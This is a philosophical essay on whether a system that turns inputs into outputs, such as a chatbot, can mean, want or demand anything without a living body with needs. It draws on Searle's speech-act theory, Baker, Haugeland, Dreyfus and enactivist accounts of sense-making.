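# Whether a system that turns inputs into outputs can mean anything without a body that has wants

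## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine that produces sentences can mean anything by them. Those who think it cannot often argue that the machine only turns inputs into outputs and has no body, so nothing can go well or badly for it, and therefore it wants nothing. Without wants, they say, it cannot make a demand or write a poem, even if its output looks like one. Their opponents look for the source of meaning in perception, in a history of training or natural selection, in the habits of people who share a language, or in the success of an interpreter who treats the machine as if it had beliefs and aims.

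A thirsty child, a parrot that has often heard the words, a recorded charity appeal and a chatbot can all produce the sentence "Give me water". Anyone who knows English understands the sentence the same way each time, but what happens when somebody brings a glass differs. The child drinks and stops asking. The parrot may ignore the glass and repeat the sentence. The recording keeps playing whether or not anyone has given anything. The chatbot will probably thank a user who types that the water has arrived, even if there is no glass.

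The child has made a request. So has the charity, though the loudspeaker it used has not. The parrot is a harder case because parrots get thirsty. This one may want water when it squawks the words, but its thirst may have nothing to do with the squawk. For a sentence to be a request, the want has to lead to the sentence in the right way, not just be present in the same animal. Much of the disagreement about chatbots concerns what that way is and whether a chatbot has wants at all.

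### Aboutness, original and borrowed

The child's wish is about water. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives as examples a person's name, a belief about the dreary weather in South Bend, Indiana, the blue stripe on a map that stands for the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a car's gas gauge. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, fears and memories, so the word has little to do with intending. The resemblance comes from Latin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to *tendere* and to a picture of the mind as a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. The target need not exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Similarly, a child in a house with dry taps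 still wants water.

The stripe on the map is about a river only because mapmakers and readers use it that way. Likewise, the word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the shopper who wrote it had milk in mind. This borrowed aboutness is called *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, which Speaks defines as intentionality that nobody can explain by the intentionality of something else. Philosophers also distinguish instructions from records by their *direction of fit*. The shopper's "milk" is an instruction, but if a detective following her had noted the same word, it would have been a record.

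The American philosopher John Searle used this distinction to argue against the claim that computers understand. He illustrated it with three remarks about thirst, which Jafarov (2019) sets side by side in *Intentionality and Perception*. "I am now thirsty", if true, reports a real desire to drink, with original intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech for dry ground and reports no aboutness, which Searle calls *as-if* intentionality. The third remark is that the French "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The French words do mean something, but only through the people who speak French. The child belongs with the first remark and the loudspeaker with the third. The dispute is almost entirely about whether the chatbot belongs with the child, the lawn or the loudspeaker.

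In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland described a simple forerunner of the chatbot, in which someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer and turns its index into a system that answers typed questions. Naive users may feel that they are in touch with another person. On the usual view, they are using a tool, and its answers are about anything only because people use it to find things out. Dennett and Haugeland call this view persuasive but add that "it is not really an argument". That is fair, since so far it only describes how the case strikes most people.

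Their own test case is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. If its owners ship it to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which match the American coin in weight, thickness, diameter and metal. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the American quarter now counts as a slug. What the machine's accepting state is about, and therefore what counts as a mistake, depends on what the owners want the machine for.

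Few philosophers mind saying this about a vending machine, but Daniel Dennett also said it about people. On his view, human aboutness has a history of design behind it too, because natural selection produced human minds, and there is no sharp line between original and derived aboutness. Jafarov replies that Dennett conflates two senses of "derived". Evolution may have produced creatures that think about water, but it did not assign a meaning to their thoughts the way a mapmaker assigns one to a blue stripe. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) also concludes that Dennett fails to show that human thoughts lack original intentionality.

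The reply has force, but it does not answer a deeper worry of Dennett's, that the inside of a head may not settle what a thought is about any better than the inside of the drinks machine settles what its states are about. The reply also has a consequence that critics of machine meaning may not welcome. If being produced by someone is different from borrowing meaning from them, then a chatbot's having been produced by engineers does not show that any aboutness it has is borrowed from them.

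### Inputs, outputs and loops

An *input-output transformation* is a rule that assigns an output to each input, or, in mathematical terms, a function $f$ from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. The definition does not specify how the input is turned into the output. People who say that a machine "only" turns inputs into outputs may mean any of three different arrangements.

A pocket calculator without a memory key is the clearest example of a system that turns inputs into outputs. Entering 7 × 8 always gives 56, regardless of earlier calculations. The output depends only on the present input, so we can write it as $y = f(x)$.

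A vending machine that sells a can for three quarters has memory. The first quarter produces nothing and the third produces a can, although the coins are alike. The machine has an internal state $s$, the number of quarters it already holds, and both its output and its next state depend on the coin together with that state:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(x_t, s_t).$$

We can treat the machine as a plain function again by counting the whole sequence of coins since the last sale as one input. "Quarter, quarter, quarter" then always yields a can. So memory alone does not stop a machine from being a system that turns inputs into outputs.

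A thermostat set to 20 degrees may be simpler inside than the vending machine, but it is in a *closed loop*, an arrangement in which a system's outputs change its own later inputs. When it reads 18, it switches the heater on. The room warms, and when the thermostat reads 20, it switches the heater off. Each reading depends partly on the thermostat's last output and partly on other things, such as the weather and open windows. If someone disconnects the thermostat and leaves it on a workbench, it still follows the same rule from temperatures to switch positions, but its outputs no longer affect its inputs. The rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system is in a closed loop, which also depends on the system's surroundings.

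A *language model*, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a string of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Give me", for example, "a" might get 20 per cent, "water" 1 per cent and "zebra" next to nothing. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the string. The network then runs again on the longer string, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. Training adjusts the network's values to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample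 answers and on scores for its own answers, so that it replies to questions and follows instructions. Many models can also use tools. When a model produces output in a certain format, other software runs a web search, runs a program or sends an email, and returns the result to the model as text.

One run of the network on a fixed string is like the calculator, with text going in and probabilities coming out. The only random step is when the sampling program draws a token. Over a whole reply, the growing string serves as memory, and each output becomes part of the next input, which forms a small closed loop through text alone. With tools, the loop can run through the world. For example, if a model deletes a file, a directory listing it receives later will not include that file.

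### Needs, wants and bodies

Shaw, in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, begins with a dehydrated Crusoe who will die without water. From here on, a *need* is something without which a system stops working or existing, whether or not the system represents it. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone had heard of it. A lawn literally needs water too, although its "thirst" is a figure of speech. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues against the view that people know their own needs by feeling them. The sailors fit his argument because they felt ill but could not tell from the feeling what they lacked.

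A *want* is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about and that is satisfied when that thing comes about. Wants and needs often occur together, as in the child, but either can occur alone. Someone can want a two-ton diamond, for example, without needing one. In English, "want" can also mean "need" ("those plants want watering"), and some philosophers hold that wanting is lacking something one needs. The distinction matters here because a want is about something and a need is not. Crusoe's tissues are short of water in the way a lamp can be short of oil, while his wanting is directed at water. Anyone who tries to derive meaning from bodily need has to explain how a shortage turns into a state that is about what would end it.

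When a chatbot prints "Give me water", any shortage of water plays no part in producing the sentence. In many data centres, the computers that run the chatbot need water for cooling, so in a sense the machine does need water. But the model would print the same words in a data centre with air cooling.

"It has no body" is just as ambiguous. *Embodiment* can mean having hardware, having sensors and limbs, or having a body that must keep itself going. A chatbot has hardware, so in the first sense the claim is false. In the second sense, the claim is true of a program that handles only text, but becomes false once engineers connect that program to a camera and a robot arm. The third sense is much harder to satisfy. An animal's tissues run down unless its own activity keeps renewing them, a condition that some theorists call *precariousness*. Hardly any machine is in that condition, and adding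 a camera and a robot arm to a chatbot doesn't bring it any closer.

Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, similarly distinguishes three features that occur together in people but, he argues, could occur separately in other systems. They are a mind's physical realisation, its causal interaction with an environment through sensing and moving, and what he calls immersion, an immediate practical grip on one's surroundings, like that of a driver who knows the width of her car without thinking in feet and inches. Immersion is a skill that doesn't depend on having to stay alive, and Wolfendale thinks a virtual avatar could supply it, though an avatar has no tissues to renew. A critic who says machines lack bodies may therefore mean that they lack this skill or that they are not mortal. A machine could in principle acquire the skill and still care no more about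 its own breakdown than a calculator does.

### Three questions, and a fourth

The question "Can a machine mean what it says?" conflates three questions. Can its output mean something? Can the machine mean something by that output? Can the machine want anything?

The first is the easiest. On most accounts, "Give me water" means what it means in English whoever or whatever produces it, including the parrot and the loudspeaker. For the second, Speaks describes a well-known account that goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker means something by her words when she intends to produce certain beliefs in her hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. What the words mean in a community then depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using them. Plausibly, the child has such an intention and the parrot doesn't. If this account is right, a system with no intentions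 means nothing by its words, even if the words themselves have meaning. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, with no hearer to influence, and that some apparently normal communication happens without such elaborate intentions.

Wanting is also a separate matter. The parrot wants plenty of things but means none of them by its English. A child who is not thirsty might say "Give me water" to put off bedtime. She means it as a request, though she lacks the want that such a request expresses (philosophers of language say she breaks its sincerity condition). She still wants to stay up. So a speaker can mean what she says while lacking one particular want, and the argument against machines needs a much stronger premise, that a system without any wants at all cannot mean anything.

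A fourth question is whether the system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers who take minds to be real treat intentionality and consciousness as two problems, and would deny that solving the first also solves the second. Searle gave consciousness a large place in his theory of mind, but on his account, as Jafarov presents it, some unconscious states are about something and some conscious states are about nothing. A finding that chatbots have no experiences would therefore not show that they mean nothing or want nothing, unless we also accept a premise that ties meaning or wanting to experience, as some authors do.

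## The argument from poems and demands

Part of the claim that machines write no poems and make no demands goes back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do whatever people know how to order it to do. She still suggested that it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if somebody could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on (quoted in Fuegi and Francis, *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 'Notes'*).

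Her remark about originating concerns where a result comes from, which is separate from whether the machine wants anything. A clerk who copies out his employer's letters still has wants, though he originates nothing in them. Dice produce sequences that nobody specified without wanting anything.

The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson brought wanting into the argument in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. In *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, Jefferson (1949) would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a lucky arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written it. He listed feelings that he said no mechanism could have, from grief when its valves fuse to anger "when it cannot get what it wants". He thought it would be easy to make a machine signal such feelings artificially.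 Under his condition, if two machines printed the same sonnet, only a machine whose feelings had produced it would pass. The thirsty parrot would also fail if its thirst had not produced its words.

The British mathematician Turing (1950) replied that, taken to its extreme, this condition would leave nobody able to tell that anyone else thinks, because the only way to be sure would be to be that person. He proposed questioning the machine as examiners question a student they suspect of repeating something without understanding it. In his imagined examination, the machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner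 points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call sustained answers of this quality "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

Chatbots can now keep up an exchange like this, but the objection remains. Turing's examination is good evidence that a machine can handle metre and connotation, but it hardly answers Jefferson's point about causes. To answer that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, a machine needs some information about what people want, but it doesn't need to want anything itself.

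Turing came closer to the issue when he said that someone might make a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, though he thought the attempt would be idiotic. He granted that the lack of such enjoyment contributes to other limitations, such as the difficulty of ordinary friendliness between a person and a machine. *Can Machines Think*, a reply to Turing, dealt with the question more briefly, observing that people usually use "machine" to mean something without consciousness, intelligence or will. That may well be how people use the word, but if a device turned out to have a will, by that definition we should just stop calling it a machine.

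### Why demands are the harder case

In November 1928 a museum in Philadelphia received the pieces of a brass automaton that Henri Maillardet had built in about 1805. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) describes how an engineer repaired it and gave it a fountain pen. It then produced four drawings and three poems, and signed the last, in French, as the work of Maillardet's automaton. Although the machine had a hand and a pen, a person had fixed in advance every letter it wrote.

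The Cybernetic Poet, a program by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, models a poet's style, metre and vocabulary and generates new verse. After processing poems by John Keats and Wendy Dennis, it produced a haiku: "You broke my soul / the juice of eternity, / the spirit of my lips." The "you" refers to no one, and no one's soul has been broken. Readers can still like the haiku or find it silly, and learning that software wrote it need not change their minds.

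Someone who defends machine poetry can say that everything that matters in a poem is on the page, but with a demand it also matters whether anybody is making it. Suppose a family receives a ransom note demanding ten thousand pounds, and the police discover that a faulty text generator printed it and that nobody is missing. The family has nothing to comply with, because nobody will collect the money or mind if it never comes.

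### What a demand expresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes speech acts as what people do with sentences, such as request, warn, promise and apologise. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle sorts them into five classes, based mainly on the point of the act, its direction of fit and the mental state the speaker expresses. He revises an earlier list by the British philosopher J. L. Austin, which he thought followed no clear principle. For example, Austin had grouped daring someone with thanking and apologising.

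| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Commit the speaker to something's being so | Words to world | Belief | "It is raining" |
| Directives | Get the hearer to do something | World to words | Want | "Give me water" |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to doing something | World to words | Intention | "I'll pay you tomorrow" |
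| Expressives | Express a feeling about something taken as fact | None | Gratitude, regret and so on | "Thank you for the water" |
| Declarations | Make something so by declaring it | Both | None | "You're fired" |

Demands are directives, and Searle writes the common form of directives as

$$!\;\uparrow\; W(H \text{ does } A).$$

The exclamation mark stands for an attempt to get the hearer to do something. The upward arrow means that the world has to change to match the words. $W$ is the speaker's want, and the bracket holds its content, that the hearer $H$ does some action $A$. Suggesting and insisting share this form but differ in strength. A general's order to clean the room and a private's request to do so differ in the speaker's rank.

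The sincerity condition of a directive, such as a demand, is that the speaker wants the hearer to do what is asked. Searle notices that language links a speech act to the speaker's state of mind. "I promise to come but I do not intend to" and "I demand that you leave but I don't want you to" both sound wrong, although neither is a contradiction. The oddity disappears in the third person, where "He demanded that she leave but didn't want her to" describes an insincere man.

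Searle takes his shopper and detective from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, and distinguishes their lists by how each man corrects a mistake. Suppose both lists include "bacon", but the shopper came home with pork chops. The detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops", but the shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his list, because the mistake was in what he bought.

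A language model in its first round of training is in the detective's position. When its predictions differ from the text, the training procedure changes the network and leaves the text alone. If all of a system's states were changed to fit the world in this way, it would have no state for a demand to express. It might hold an accurate record that a water tank is empty, but have no state that refilling the tank would satisfy. Later training on scores for the model's own answers might give it states like the shopper's, but the rival accounts differ on whether it does.

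Direction of fit isn't enough to make something a want, because thermostats have something like it too. When the room's temperature differs from the setting, the room changes to match, so the definition of a want, read literally, covers thermostats. Most people don't believe that thermostats want warm rooms, so they need a further condition. A natural one is that whoever wants something must stand to gain or lose.

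### The argument in steps

With that condition in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A demand expresses a want.
2. A system has wants only if something is at stake for it, so that things can go well or badly for it.
3. Something is at stake only for a system with a body that must keep itself going.
4. A system that only transforms inputs into outputs has no such body.
5. So a system that only transforms inputs into outputs has no wants.
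6. So it demands nothing.

To apply this to a chatbot, someone also has to show that a chatbot is a system of that sort.

The version for poems replaces the first premise with the claim that a poem expresses something its author feels or cares about, and the second with the claim that an author can feel or care only if something is at stake for her. The rest of the argument is the same, and it concludes that the system writes no poem. Its first premise is much easier to doubt than the one about demands. Crosthwaite connects the idea that literature expresses a unique individual with the Romantic period, when watchmakers were also building their clockwork writers. He also draws on a survey by Brian McHale, which treats all literature as partly mechanical because form, rhyme and metre constrain what a writer can express. McHale's most extreme example is the American poet Jackson Mac Low, who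 left the outcome entirely to a procedure. If Mac Low's texts are poems, a poem need not express anything its author felt. What makes a text a poem is a separate dispute, but it is clear without a theory of literature that demands have something to do with wanting.

Is the argument valid? The middle of it is. Write $T$ for "only transforms inputs into outputs", $B$ for "has a body that must keep itself going", $S$ for "has something at stake" and $W$ for "has wants". Premises 2 to 4 then give

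$$T \Rightarrow \neg B \Rightarrow \neg S \Rightarrow \neg W,$$

and if they are true, line 5 is true. The trouble comes at the last step. Premise 1 is about *expressing* a want and line 5 is about *having* one, and Searle is explicit that people express states they don't have. An insincere speaker expresses the want anyway.

A person can demand something without wanting it. A landlord might demand the keys by Friday while hoping that his tenant will refuse, so that he can take her to court. He has still made the demand, and the tenant meets it if she hands over the keys. A union's spokeswoman might likewise demand a five per cent rise that she personally thinks unwise, but the demand is the union's, whatever her own opinion. A chatbot can be in a somewhat similar position. If a debt-collection firm has one write "Pay £200 by Friday" to its customers, the firm is making a real demand, even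 though nobody there chose the words. The chatbot may be less like the spokeswoman, who agreed to speak for the union, than like the charity's loudspeaker, but the customer owes a reply in either case.

So the premises support only the conclusion that such a system makes no sincere demand of its own. They don't show that it makes no demands, much less that its words mean nothing. Assertions express beliefs, and declarations, on Searle's list, express no mental state at all, so a lack of wants doesn't affect either.

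Searle's definition of directives as attempts suggests a way to repair the argument, since an attempt needs an aim. The landlord wants his day in court and the spokeswoman wants to do her job. If nobody can perform any speech act without wanting *something*, then a system with no wants, like the loudspeaker, makes no demands, sincere or insincere, and no assertions or promises either. This argument is better than the original, but it depends on an extra premise linking speech acts to agency, and facts about the body and its needs don't establish that premise.

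### Baker's argument without a body

In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defends such a link without relying on bodies. She argues that agents must be able to form intentions, which takes a first-person perspective, and that machines lack this perspective and so are not agents. Since asserting, asking and promising are intentional actions, she concludes that computers do none of them. She mentions the complaints that computers have no natural interests and are not properly embodied, but treats her own objection as separate. For the sake of argument, she grants that computers have thoughts in the weak sense of internal states with content; on this view, a computer could have states about water and still be unable to ask for any.

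She follows the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda in holding that to intend something is to endorse the thought "I shall do A". No name or description can replace the "I". In her example, J. Johnson, a multi-millionaire, loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but doesn't believe that he himself is. Later he wins the state lottery around the day the paper reports the collapse of Johnson's business empire. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. These are different beliefs, since either can be true while the other is false.

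Printing "I" doesn't show that a computer can think of itself in the first person, since a bottle of poison can carry the label "Don't drink me". Baker distinguishes people from computers by the errors each can make. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack instead, but she can't be wrong about whose chest it is. A computer called Q might answer every question about Q correctly and yet answer every question that calls for "I" as if it were another computer, R. Baker concludes that "I" is just another name for a computer. She compares a machine that scans itself to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which defrosting itself is no different from defrosting the refrigerator that it happens to be.

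She also argues that a programmer could not add the missing perspective, because no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that is me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer.

The Johnson story shows that there are two kinds of belief, but a machine might also be in Johnson's position. Suppose a warehouse robot drives to its charger whenever its own battery reading is low. It receives a message that unit 7 has a low battery. The robot is unit 7, but nothing in its memory connects that label with its own battery, so it keeps stacking boxes until it stops. The robot therefore treats information about itself differently from information about a unit that is in fact itself. Baker says machines lack this distinction, though having it doesn't prove that the robot is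 self-conscious.

Baker's argument and the argument from the body also give different results for dogs and computers. A hungry dog has a body to maintain and wants food, so the body argument does not rule out its demanding to be fed. In 1981 Baker held that dogs cannot entertain propositions and so are not full agents. A self-conscious computer with no needs would pass Baker's test but fail the body argument's.

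Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, attacks her argument in two places. He thinks that Castañeda's account of intention is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose seconds he needed to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. Berkich prefers the account of the American philosopher Donald Davidson, on which someone does A with the intention of doing B if she favours doing B, she believes that doing A will achieve it, and this attitude and belief cause her action in the right way.

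The last condition excludes flukes. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London", hoping to reach England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's hope caused him to board, and he got what he hoped for, but only by accident. Davidson's account does not refer to an "I". Baker could answer that the belief must still be about oneself, but Berkich replies that a system can represent what is in fact itself without having the self-conscious thought "I".

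Berkich also criticizes Baker's idea of programming, which he compares to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a notched disk. Machines with sensors pick up information that no programmer supplied, and machines that learn change their own rules. Turing had already suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it. Berkich's example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control chose their destinations, and the rovers mapped the obstacles and picked their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that he would need further argument to show that computation can produce beliefs and attitudes at all.

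Berkich reports that Baker later revised her view and credited infants and dogs with a rudimentary first-person perspective, which requires no concept of oneself. A dog can want a bone and dig where the bone is without having such a concept. Baker reserved the robust perspective, which includes self-consciousness, for persons. Berkich thinks the rudimentary kind may leave room for a minimal sort of machine agency.

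He seems right that forming an intention need not involve a thought about "I". But Davidson's account requires a favourable attitude where Baker's required a first-person perspective, and a favourable attitude is a want or something very close to one. The rovers got their destinations from Earth. Davidson's account doesn't settle whether *Spirit* was in favour of reaching the next crater, but the argument from the body implies that it was not.

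### Which premise each account rejects

Those who trace meaning to living need accept the whole argument, and premises 2 and 3 are theirs. Most of the others object somewhere in the middle. Anyone who grounds words in the senses can agree that a text-only chatbot means nothing, but will say that it lacks perception and action, which a robot could have without having to keep itself alive. For them premise 3 asks for the wrong kind of body. (Searle's own Chinese room argument, about a man who answers messages in a language he cannot read, doesn't depend on wants either.)

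Teleosemantics also conflicts with premise 3. If selection or training can give a state the function of bringing something about, then that state can succeed or fail even in a system that has no tissues to renew. Functionalists reject premise 2 because they think a want is any state that plays the causal role of a want, and that role does not obviously require having something to lose. Interpretationists such as Dennett also reject premise 2, because they hold that a system wants water if attributing that want to it predicts its behavior well enough.

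Philosophers who locate meaning in public language can accept premise 1 but reject the last step. On their view, "Give me water" is a demand because of its place in a practice that speaker and hearer share, and it can still be a demand on an occasion when the speaker has no inner want. Engineers are more likely than philosophers to dispute the remaining premise, premise 4. They can point out that a model that uses tools or runs a robot is in a closed loop with the world, so "only transforms inputs into outputs" may not describe it.

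## The view that meaning needs a living body with needs

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He meant that nobody can understand a story without caring how things turn out, and that only someone who cares about who she is can care about the outcome.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells one of Haugeland's examples, about a friend who kept a white rat. The rat usually followed her around campus, but one day a dog frightened it and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, to applause from passers-by. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful, so to choose the right one, a translator has to see that she was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that seeing this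 required a sense of self that such an incident could compromise.

He also used a fable by Aesop. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off its tail. After the snake nearly ruins the farm by biting the animals, the farmer brings it sweets and proposes that they be friends again, since they are now even. The snake refuses because the farmer will never forget the loss of his son, and the snake will never forget the loss of its tail. A reader who had only the facts might find the farmer's offer sensible.

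These examples now look wrong if they are meant to predict what computers will fail to understand. Haugeland distinguished the need to care from three other ways that understanding something can depend on a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only in light of the earlier moves. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" makes sense only to someone who knows what people do with wet coats. And some stories make sense only to a reader who keeps track of the whole situation. In one, Khoja tries to haul the moon's reflection out of a well, falls on his back, and is proud to see the moon in the sky again. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, grants that language models now appear to cope with all three, and reports that ChatGPT correctly took the coat, not the tub, to be wet. A current chatbot can usually explain the rat story as well.

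Lemelin replies that caring changes what all of a system's other capacities are, rather than adding one more. He calls this a *transformative* theory and contrasts it with *additive* theories, on which a system comes to understand by acquiring one capacity after another. Aeroplanes have their own way of flying, different from that of birds, but Lemelin denies that language models have their own way of understanding, because he thinks a system that doesn't care has no world of things for its words to be about.

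Lemelin supports this with Haugeland's later work on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used "care" for the way a person's own existence is an issue for her. She inherits a situation she didn't choose, is busy with what is in front of her, and acts with a view to what she might become. Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division and keeps to the standards of her field because getting things right matters to who she is. If her results keep failing to fit, she may have to give up the framework that made her a biologist of that kind. Haugeland reads Heidegger's "death" as this sort of collapse, and Lemelin says explicitly that biological self-preservation is not the point.

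Haugeland's argument therefore supports only part of the argument from the body. If it works, understanding requires something at stake (premise 2), but what is at stake is a person's understanding of herself. Haugeland gives no reason to think that only a body that must keep itself going could have that at stake, and he wrote that machines lack a personality "at present". Lemelin's reply also means that no translation test could confirm or refute the claim. The case for it then rests on his analysis of human understanding, which is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that a good enough translator must have understood the story.

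### What makes a fact relevant

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people's needs have already organised the situation they are in, so they don't begin with neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. A walker who has run out of water notices a stream, a churchyard tap and a house with a light on, but not how many fence posts she has passed. A program with a complete list of these facts would need a rule for picking out the relevant ones, and another for when to apply that rule.

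The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky hoped that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus answered that the real difficulty was knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation. Durt, Froese and Fuchs quote this answer in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* and concede that language models now often do seem to know which facts are relevant, at least for practical purposes. They still don't think the models understand anything. They explain the apparent knowledge by saying that much of meaning lies in patterns in how people use language, and that a model trained on enough writing picks up those patterns.

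GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic that asked whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. It said it had felt more anxious in general and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus. GPT-3 can't catch a virus, but its answer reads like what many people who could had written about their worries.

Dreyfus may well be right that people's needs make facts relevant, but those needs also shape what people write, and a program can use the resulting patterns without having needs of its own. For example, thirsty walkers write about streams and rarely about fence posts. Dreyfus can still say that the stream matters to the walker and not to the program, but that claim requires an account of what it is for something to matter to a system.

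### How a living thing comes to have a stake

The biological version of the view tries to give such an account without assuming language or self-understanding. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas set out the main idea in 1966. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings to keep existing. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called systems that produce themselves in this way *autopoietic*. Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo later built on this in what they call the *enactive* approach to the mind.

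The account starts from a process that must renew itself. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a cell. Metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and fats, which fold and assemble into larger parts such as the membrane. The membrane controls the flow of nutrients and waste that metabolism depends on. If any of these processes stops for long, the others start to fail too.

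This kind of precariousness requires more than being breakable. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a "glider" from the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. A glider is a small pattern that keeps re-forming as it moves across the grid, and a stray switched-on cell in its path can destroy it. They use the glider as a toy model and don't claim that it is alive.

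If a process has to renew itself, some things help it continue and others hinder it. In an interview with Emerj, the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard compared a rock with a candle flame. A rock left alone lasts indefinitely, and its pieces remain if somebody smashes it, but a flame stops existing when it is cut off from what keeps it going. Bickhard says that whatever maintains a system like the flame is functional for it, and that this is how the difference between success and failure arises in nature.

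But a flame can't do anything about running short of air. Thompson (2011) argues that to have purposes or standards, a system needs not only self-production but also what Di Paolo calls *adaptivity*, the ability to monitor its own condition and regulate itself according to whether things are getting better or worse. Self-production alone distinguishes only existing from not existing, but an adaptive system can also be doing badly and act before it is too late. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) therefore think "autopoietic enactivism" is a misleading name for their approach, because its most important developments extend or even depart from Maturana and Varela's theory.

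Enactive authors' favourite example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar on one side than the other. The bacterium can swim, or it can tumble, which leaves it facing a more or less random direction. It keeps swimming while the sugar gets more concentrated and tumbles when the sugar gets thinner, which is enough to move it towards the sugar. Suppose that a bacterium in a narrow channel swims for two seconds on average before tumbling when it is heading towards the sugar and for one second when it is heading away, and that each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. It then spends two thirds of its time heading towards the sugar, and drifts that way at a third of its swimming speed. It absorbs the sugar and uses it to maintain the parts it swims with.

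Sugar has the same chemistry whether or not there are bacteria, but it is food only for something that can live on it. Enactive authors say that an organism gives its surroundings significance in this sense, and they call the process *sense-making*. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami describe glucose as something the bacterium encounters as worth pursuing, and say that this meaning doesn't reduce to glucose's chemical properties.

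I think the best part of this account is what it implies about mistakes. Suppose a researcher replaces the sugar with a sweetener that sets off the same receptors but can't feed the bacterium. The bacterium swims towards the sweetener and starves. Something has gone wrong by the bacterium's own standard, whatever anybody wanted it for. For the drinks machine in Panama, by contrast, only the owners' wishes determine whether accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Dennett, who came up with that machine, grew more sympathetic to the biological view late in his life. The account also explains how a shortage could become something like a state directed at what would end it. A bacterium that is short of sugar regulates its swimming in a way that tends to bring it to sugar, whereas a lamp that is low on oil just burns out.

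In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) turn the account into a test for whether something is an agent. They apply three conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde to both the bacterium and ChatGPT.

| Condition | Bacterium | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system sustains itself and marks itself off from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People build and maintain it, and the hardware runs regardless of what it is computing |
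| Normativity: the system's standards come from what it needs in order to continue | Sugar is good for it and poison is bad | Developers set its training targets, and it runs no risk of degrading if it does badly |
| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It swims and takes in sugar | It mostly responds to prompts, though its own earlier output and added tools give it more initiative |

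The last condition is needed because a living system can benefit without doing anything. When a nurse looks after a patient, the patient benefits by her own standards, but the nurse is the one acting.

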